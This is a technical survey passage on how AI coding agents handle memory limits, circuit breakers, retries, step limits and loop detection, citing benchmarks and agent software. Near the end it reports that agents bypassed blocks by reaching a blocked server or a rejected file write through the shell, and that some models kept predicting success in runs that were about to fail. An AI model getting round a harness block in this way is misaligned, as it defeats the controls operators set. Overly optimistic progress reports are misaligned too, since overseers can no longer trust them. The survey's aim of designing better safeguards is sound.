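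One task, for example, is to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages and can run out of memory before they write any code. Others write the calculations with Python's standard library, which takes much less memory. Agents whose methods need little memory therefore have an advantage under a tight limit, while a generous limit favors agents that make good use of large tools.

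A six-point gap is large for a leaderboard, but single runs can differ by that much by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that scores on another coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Chance is an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's gap, however, because the gap was statistically significant (p < 0.01). gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) reports Anthropic's advice to set the hard limit near three times the specification and to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below three points.

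Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose time, processor and memory limits that should not affect the scores. Other benchmarks count memory failures against the agent. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, treats running out of memory as the agent's mistake. This is fair if the agent can find out its memory limit and measure how much memory it is using.

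### What a model can do with memory information

Agents often lack information about their memory limits and use. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI exposed no memory limit, no policy for running out of memory and no tool that reports memory use. An agent with a shell can run `free`, but inside a container this command usually reports the memory of the whole machine. An agent limited to 16 GB on a 128 GB server may therefore overestimate how much memory it has left.

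The reason for a failure can be just as unclear. A process that the kernel kills for using too much memory typically returns exit code 137, but so does any process that receives the kill signal, including one that the harness stopped at its time limit. In one group of *AOS-Bench* trials, text about running out of memory appeared 1,807 times. Most of it was the agent's own reasoning, such as "the build was killed, likely memory, retrying with fewer jobs". The researchers could confirm at most three memory kills in all their trials, though their containers lacked a usable counter to settle the other cases. Retrying with fewer jobs is sensible after a memory failure but wastes time if the cause was something else.

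A model with correct information can plan its memory use. Suppose the training job uses 11 GB of the 16 GB and each parallel test process needs 1.5 GB. Running three test processes would bring the total to 15.5 GB, which fits, but running eight would bring it to 23 GB. The model can run three now, or wait until training ends and then run eight. It can also process a large file in parts, or stop a server it no longer needs. Cleanup is important in long runs because repeated test runs can leave memory occupied.

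Agents that know their memory limit can still exceed it. *AOS-Bench* told its agents that they had four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, but did not enforce the memory limit. On workloads of 20 tasks, the share of trials that exceeded 8 GB ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 40% for Kimi K3. Half of the 12 overruns came from a single workload containing a task that needed about 5 GB alone. To avoid those overruns, an agent would have had to predict that task's needs and hold back other work while it ran.

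More advice did not clearly help either. When *AOS-Bench* gave GLM-5.3 extra guidance on resources and on when to take on tasks, the model accepted more work, but its success rate fell from 44.4% to 39.2%. With a fixed rule of two tasks at a time, the success rate was 42.8%. These differences may be due to chance, since there were only five workloads, but they give no reason to prefer elaborate planning by the model over a simple cap in the harness.

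During a burst of memory use, the model is usually still waiting for the command to finish, and even an immediate warning would come too late. Zheng and colleagues measured memory growth as fast as 3 GB a second, which would use up 5 GB of free memory in less than two seconds.

Ordinary monitoring software can react in tens of milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues consider this too slow as well and put their controls in the kernel, but their own figures make the case less clear, since the fastest burst would add about 150 MB in 50 milliseconds, which a modest reserve could absorb. TenonAgent makes its decisions outside the kernel, and the kernel carries them out. It worked well with an emergency reserve of 12.5% of memory, but failures appeared when the researchers cut that reserve to 5% and also kept the early-warning zone small.

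The most useful time to inform the model is therefore between commands. The kernel can record a control group's peak memory, so a harness could add a line such as "peak memory 3.1 GB, limit 4 GB" to each result, using only a few tokens. The model could also use that measurement to declare how much memory the next run of the same tests will need. Without it, the model would have to guess, and no published test shows whether models estimate memory any better than they estimate tokens.

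## Circuit breakers and the detection of loops

Quotas and memory limits cap what an agent can use, but the agent can still use its whole allowance on attempts that cannot succeed. Circuit breakers stop calls to a service that keeps failing. Loop detectors identify when an agent keeps repeating itself even though the service works.

### The three states of a circuit breaker

Michael Nygard popularized the software circuit breaker in the book *Release It!* (2007). The name comes from the electrical switch that cuts off a circuit carrying too much current. All calls to a service go through the breaker, which is always in one of three states:

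- While it is closed, calls reach the service and the breaker counts the failures.
- If too many calls fail, it opens and answers every call with an immediate error, without contacting the service.
- After a waiting period it becomes half-open and lets a test call through. It closes if the call succeeds and opens again if the call fails.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives example thresholds for agents. The breaker opens when half the calls in a 60-second window fail or after five timeouts in a row, and it tests the service every 30 seconds. (AWS calls the states "healthy", "degraded" and "open".)

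Suppose a script in the overnight run requests a batch of images from a dataset server every two seconds, and the server starts returning errors at 10:10:00.

| Time | State of the breaker | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10:00 | Closed | The first call fails |
| 10:10:28 | Opens | The 15th failure means that half of the last 30 calls have failed |
| 10:10:58 | Half-open, then open | The test call fails |
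| 10:11:28 to 10:13:58 | Half-open six times, then open | Six more test calls fail |
| 10:14:00 | Open | The server recovers |
| 10:14:28 | Half-open, then closed | The test call succeeds and the downloads resume |

The script makes 22 failed calls during the outage instead of the 120 it would have made at its normal rate, but the downloads resume 28 seconds late.

These thresholds suit a busy service better than a single agent. If an agent calls a service once every five minutes, a 60-second window contains at most one call, and a single error produces a failure rate of 100%. The breaker therefore needs a minimum number of calls before it acts on the rate. AWS recommends storing the breaker's state where every agent can read it, so that one agent's failed calls also stop the others from calling the service.

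### How retries multiply

Retries help with brief faults, but several layers of software may each retry without information about the others. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) points out that a developer who wraps a framework's call in a retry policy puts a second retry loop around the framework's own.

In the overnight run, the model might run a failing download command three times. Each time, the script makes three attempts, and the network library sends three requests per attempt. The server receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one file, and a fourth layer would make it 81. If every request times out after 30 seconds, the 27 requests take 13.5 minutes, and the model gets its first error message after nine of them.

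The simplest remedy is to retry in only one layer and have the others pass the error on. A breaker around the network requests also helps. With AWS's thresholds, it would open after the fifth timeout at the latest and immediately reject nearly all of the other 22 requests.

Retries from many clients can also keep a service from recovering. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which tests how systems switch between model providers, describes a case where 100 requests moved at once to a backup provider with a strict rate limit, such as 15 requests a minute. Every rejected request waited exactly two seconds and tried again, so the backup faced up to 3,000 requests a minute and stayed blocked. Jitter, a random variation in the waiting time, spreads the retries out. But random waits that average two seconds would still produce 3,000 requests a minute, so the waits also have to grow. *FailureAtlas* (2026),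 a catalog of such failures, recommends exponential backoff (multiplying the wait after each failure) with jitter, plus a circuit breaker shared by all clients.

Some calls are unsafe to repeat. If a request to rent a machine times out, the provider may have rented it anyway, and a second request would rent another. Many services therefore accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) tested whether models reuse the correct key after a timeout when the prompt also contains an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the correct key every time. A harness can avoid the problem by attaching the key itself. A half-open breaker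 should test the service with a harmless request, such as reading a status page.

### Step limits

A step limit caps the number of model or tool calls in a run. The tianpan.co blog post *Agent Circuit Breakers* compares it to a household fuse because it acts once, after the agent has used up its steps. A step limit ends the whole run, even if a failing service would have recovered a minute later. A circuit breaker blocks only that service while the agent continues with other work, and it allows calls again when the service recovers.

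The number of steps is also a poor measure of cost, because calls become more expensive as the conversation grows. According to the blog post, developers tend to raise the step limit when a hard task reaches it, which makes the next runaway more expensive.

A step limit is still useful because it doesn't depend on judging what the agent is doing. Common frameworks such as LangChain, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK offer one, but developers sometimes leave it out or put it in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that searches source code for loops of model calls, tool calls or similar steps that have no effective limit. The tool reported 74 such loops in 6,549 repositories, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

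One of the loops ran for as long as the model's replies contained another tool call. After each web search, the code added the result to the conversation and called the model again. The 47 projects are fewer than 1% of the repositories, but the tool may have missed others. It also can't detect an agent that has a proper limit but makes no progress before reaching it.

### Loops in which every call succeeds

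A circuit breaker counts failed calls, but an agent can loop without any call failing. In a post titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro* on Google's AI developer forum, a user describes an app in which that model called the same tool for hours, in some cases 37, and each call succeeded. The user reports a bill of more than £400 for 83 model calls in one day. A breaker around the tool would have stayed closed. The exchange of messages between two agents in *Agents of Chaos* didn't involve a failing service either.

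The sign to watch for in an agent is therefore a lack of progress. Progress heartbeats can reveal this when the task has a natural measure of progress, such as the number of passing tests. When the task has no such measure, most detectors check for repetition instead.

Estimates of how often agents loop depend heavily on how a loop is defined. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, used a model to classify about 43,000 recorded runs of a coding agent at Meta and found loops in 5.21%. They counted repeated calls, repeated edits to the same file and long, unproductive reasoning as loops if the agent made little or no progress.

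Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, counted any run in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments and got the same result at least once more. They used 300 tasks from CodeGym, a benchmark of programming puzzles that agents solve through tool calls, and ran them with the full conversation and with automatic summaries:

| Model | Runs with a loop, full conversation | Runs with a loop, with summaries |
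|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The summaries began at 4,096 tokens for the Qwen models and 1,400 for Gemini, far below the limits of a normal coding agent, so the increase is probably smaller in ordinary work. It seems clear that the increase comes from losing the record of the latest call. Removing that record from Qwen3-8B's context raised the share of next actions that repeated the call from 3.3% to 48.8%.

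Runs with loops failed more often than runs without them. For example, 48% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs with loops failed, compared with 12% of its other runs. Part of this gap may exist because harder tasks take longer, which gives the model more chances to repeat a call.

### The rules in real detectors

The table lists rules from OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, AG2's *LoopDetector* and *loop_detection.go* from the coding agent Crush. The Gemini CLI rules come from koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, a detector modeled on Gemini CLI, and from *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, a code change by Gemini CLI developer SandyTao520 (2026).

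| Agent software | Pattern | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Same action and same result | 4 times | Can stop the run |
| OpenHands | Same action ends in an error | 3 times | Can stop the run |
| OpenHands | Messages without user input or progress | 3 in a row | Can stop the run |
| OpenHands | Two actions alternate, with the same results | 6 cycles | Can stop the run |
| Gemini CLI | Same call and arguments | 5 in a row | Sends the model a message, then stops at the second detection |
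| Gemini CLI | A second model judges that the agent is stuck | First check at turn 40 | Reports a loop |
| OpenClaw (off by default) | Same call and arguments | 10 times for a warning, 20 with the same result for a block | Warns, then blocks |
| OpenClaw, after compaction | Same call and result | 3 times | Ends the run |
| Crush | Same call and result | More than 5 of the last 10 steps | Reports a loop |
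| AG2 | Same call and arguments | 3 in a row | Warns |

OpenHands has a fifth rule, for repeated errors about a full context window. OpenDev detects a repeated call within three repetitions and then asks the user whether to allow it, but in an overnight run nobody would be there to answer. Bui added this check because limits on the number of cycles had been too coarse to catch agents that kept trying to read a file that didn't exist.

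These rules take little compute because they need no model calls, but each has gaps. Crush's rule can't detect two alternating calls, since each appears exactly five times in ten steps and the rule requires more than five. OpenHands compares the model's stated thoughts as well as its actions, so a model that rewords its reasoning before each identical command might escape the rule.

Rules that compare only the calls can raise false alarms. For example, an agent that prints the end of a training log five times in a row may see new lines each time. Rules that also compare results would avoid this false alarm, but they can miss a real loop if the output contains something that always changes, such as a running time. OpenClaw therefore ignores details such as durations and process numbers when it compares shell commands.

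An agent waiting for a job can trigger even a careful loop-detection rule. If it checks every half hour whether the training process exists and gets "RUNNING" each time, it repeats the same call with the same result. A check that prints the current step number avoids this as long as training advances, and an alarm is justified if the number stops changing.

The second model in Gemini CLI is meant to find loops that exact rules miss, but it misclassified batch work as loops. According to SandyTao520, it flagged agents that were adding headers to many files because its input included only the recent turns, not the user's request. The fix added the request to the input and instructed the model to compare the arguments of the calls. It also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and lengthened the usual interval between checks from 3 turns to 10. The accompanying tests check that the code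 works as intended but don't measure how often the model is right.

Users have reported other false alarms. LyalinDotCom, in *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, describes a loop warning from Gemini CLI during a slow file search. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, Cursor's staff say that a detector for repeated text probably cut off a correct answer because it contained a long run of zeros.

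Accuracy figures for loop detectors are rare. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) compared a detector for repeated text with human judgments of 81 outputs. About 88% of the detector's alarms were correct, and it caught 82% of the real loops. Tool calls are probably harder to judge than text, because the same call can be useful at one point in a run and pointless at another.

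### Repeated tests in ordinary debugging

Innocent-looking repetition was common in the 144 coding runs in *AgentCgroup*. Zheng and colleagues found groups of three or more consecutive shell calls that ran the same test command in 28 of 33 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 (85%) and in 108 of 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash (97%). GLM averaged 3.9 groups per run, and the longest group contained 56 calls. The groups took up 7.4% of execution time with Haiku and 20.5% with GLM.

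A detector that looked only at shell commands and stopped the agent at the third identical test would have ended 136 of the 144 runs. Zheng and colleagues call these groups of repeated commands retry loops, but many of them are probably normal debugging, in which an agent runs the tests, edits the code and runs the same tests again. Claude Code has a separate tool for editing files, so the agent may have edited files between shell calls that the paper counts as consecutive. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or whether the test results changed.

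Two of the real rules would respond as follows, assuming one edit between test runs:

| Between test runs, the agent | Gemini CLI's rule for repeated calls | Crush's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Alarm at the fifth run | Alarm, unless the output keeps changing |
| Edits the code, and the results change | No alarm | No alarm |
| Edits the code, and the results stay the same | No alarm | No alarm |

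The rules therefore don't stop ordinary debugging, but they miss an agent that makes and undoes the same edit all night. In Gemini CLI, the edits interrupt the streak. In Crush, the test command makes up only half of the last ten steps, which is too few to trigger the rule. OpenHands' rule for alternating actions would probably miss the loop too, because editing, testing, undoing and testing again is a cycle of four steps.

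Repeated errors are no better a sign of failure. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 60 coding runs, of which 50 succeeded. The same error message appeared more than once in 45 of the 60 runs, including 36 of the successful ones. A harness that ended each run at its first repeated error would have stopped nine of the ten failing runs, but also 72% of the successful ones.

A single turn limit didn't separate the two groups either. On one code library, failed runs took 45 turns and successful ones 20, but on another the figures were 36 and 31. TokenEconomizer, a program that controls coding agents from outside, therefore uses simple rules only to decide when to look more closely:

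1. After each tool call, it checks for repeated errors, many errors close together, or a run that is much longer than earlier successful runs on the same code.
2. If it finds one of these signs, a second model reads a short digest of recent actions and judges whether the agent is stuck.
3. If the judge is confident that it is, the agent receives a summary of what it has been doing and a request to try something else.
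4. If the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the run ends.

A separate rule can end an extremely long run without the judge's approval, but only if the agent is also re-editing the same code, producing many errors and repeating one of them. Across five combinations of agent and model, TokenEconomizer lowered the average cost per task by 18.4% to 30.9%, counting the cost of its own model calls, with similar success rates. It also removed unused tools and gave agents notes from earlier tasks, so loop detection accounts for only part of the savings.

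*IACDM* (2026), a method for developing software with AI, has a debugging rule that uses fewer resources. It counts failing test runs and blocks the next one after a small number of failures, though this threshold is not based on data. A passing run or a written diagnosis of the failure's cause resets the counter, so the agent can keep debugging as long as it has a new explanation each time. But the model writes the diagnoses, and it could produce a plausible one after every failure without getting closer to a solution.

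### Messages, blocks and training

Once a detector has found a loop, the mildest response is to tell the model. *Wink* does this with a second model that reviews the agent's recent steps at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. If the reviewer finds a problem, the harness adds advice to the agent's conversation, such as to stop rereading an unchanged file.

Nanda and colleagues report that 94% of runs recovered after receiving one such message about a reasoning problem, the category that includes loops. This figure overstates the effect of the messages because runs that received several were counted separately, and some agents would have recovered without help. A 15-day experiment with the system switched on for half of the live traffic provides better evidence. Those sessions used significantly fewer tokens and needed fewer interventions by engineers, although the experiment covered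 all kinds of misbehavior, not just loops.

Messages also stopped loops in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that uses open models to run genetics software. A reminder to summarize and finish ended 12 of 14 loops.

They worked much less well for small models that operate a desktop by clicking and typing. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) detected loops in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and added a written reflection on how to recover. The model still repeated the exact same action 61.5% of the time, and 93% of these runs failed. Lee and Choi then had the model propose four actions after a loop and removed any that matched the loop. This change alone raised the success rate of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B by about two percentage points. The model could often produce a different action even though it didn't choose one when told to.

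A harness can also refuse the repeated call. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that returned the earlier result with a warning. Repeated calls that actually ran fell from 57.3% of Qwen3-8B's tasks to 5.7%, but the model kept proposing them:

| Setup | Tasks with a proposed repeat | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 69.8% | 23,900 | 25.1% |
| Blocker | 71.3% | 24,900 | 25.3% |
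| DeLoop training | 13.6% | 12,700 | 25.9% |

The blocker saved no tokens because the model still had to write every call that the harness blocked. It would help more when running the tool itself uses a lot of resources or when repeating an action does damage.

DeLoop trains the model to avoid repetition. It takes a looping action from one of the model's own runs as a bad example and the first later action that breaks the loop as a good one, then trains the model to prefer the second. This requires no human labels. The training nearly halved the number of tokens Qwen3-8B used, with little change in success. For Qwen3-32B, it raised the share of solved tasks from 37.7% to 44.8%. These are small models on short puzzles, so it is unknown how much a leading model would benefit in a long coding run.

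OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection* describes another option, in which a stronger model takes over for one turn before the cheaper one resumes. A cap on the number of these turns limits the cost.

### What the model should do when a breaker opens

An open breaker returns an error, and the model can respond sensibly only if the text explains it. If the message is just "Request failed", the model may retry. A better message includes the service's name, the reason for the error, the time of the next test call, and the alternatives the agent may use. For the dataset server, it could read: "Image server unavailable, 15 of the last 30 requests failed, next test at 10:10:58. You may use the mirror."

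The model should then change its plan. While the server is down, it can write the test script or try the training code on images it has already downloaded. If the outage leaves too little time to finish training by morning, the model can train on fewer images and say so in its report. AWS likewise advises agents to try an equivalent tool first, then continue with reduced quality, and finally hand the problem to a person. It also recommends telling users when quality has dropped.

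A model can also give up too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents with a fault that made two tool calls fail and then disappeared. In 10 of 816 runs, the agent escalated the problem and left the code unchanged. In all ten, the fault had first appeared in the editing tool. The model Terra escalated in nine of its 15 runs in which the editor failed first, but in none of the 87 in which the shell did. Other runs succeeded by continuing with a different tool. A message that the fault is temporary might have prevented some of these escalations.

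Switching tools is a good response when one tool has a fault, but it defeats the breaker if the new tool reaches the same service. For example, when the harness blocks an agent's download tool, the agent may write a shell command that contacts the same server. The breaker doesn't count these calls, and they add load to a server that is still recovering. In the tests for *Ring-0 by Default*, agents similarly wrote a file through the shell after the file tool had rejected the write. How often agents bypass circuit breakers this way is unknown.

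The message should therefore say that the service is unavailable by any route. The breaker should be somewhere all traffic passes through, such as a network proxy that handles requests from both the tools and the shell. The proxy has to block by service, not by tool, so that a permitted mirror remains available.

### Whether a model can recognize its own loop

A model needs a record of its earlier actions to recognize a loop, and compaction can remove that record. Restoring it only partly solves the problem. With summaries switched on, Qwen3-8B still repeated a call that was in its context word for word in 25.2% of runs. Summaries that listed every earlier action hardly helped, and 52.0% to 62.7% of runs still had loops.

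Larger models probably get stuck in loops less often. OpenClaw's documentation says that flagship models rarely need its main detector, which is why it is off by default, and koda_core's developers write that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and rely on the model instead. Neither source gives measurements. In Meta's data, loops were more common with Claude Opus 4.5 (3.59% of runs) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.18%), although developers may have given Opus harder tasks. No comparable figures exist for the models of late 2026.

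OpenClaw enables its post-compaction check by default for all models. The check is narrow enough to cause few false alarms, and it runs when a model is most likely to have lost its record.

Loops without exact repetition are harder for both the model and the harness to detect. An agent may try a new approach at every step and still get no closer to its goal. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work in a terminal, found that they usually keep going after an unrecoverable error, and recommends capping the effort they put into recovery. The post on tianpan.co suggests asking the model every few steps what it has achieved and what remains, and stopping if the answers don't change. The answers may be too optimistic, since the models in *BAGEN* mostly kept predicting success in runs that were about to fail. For the overnight run, the harness could instead record the network's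 test accuracy after each change and alert the model when ten changes in a row bring no improvement.
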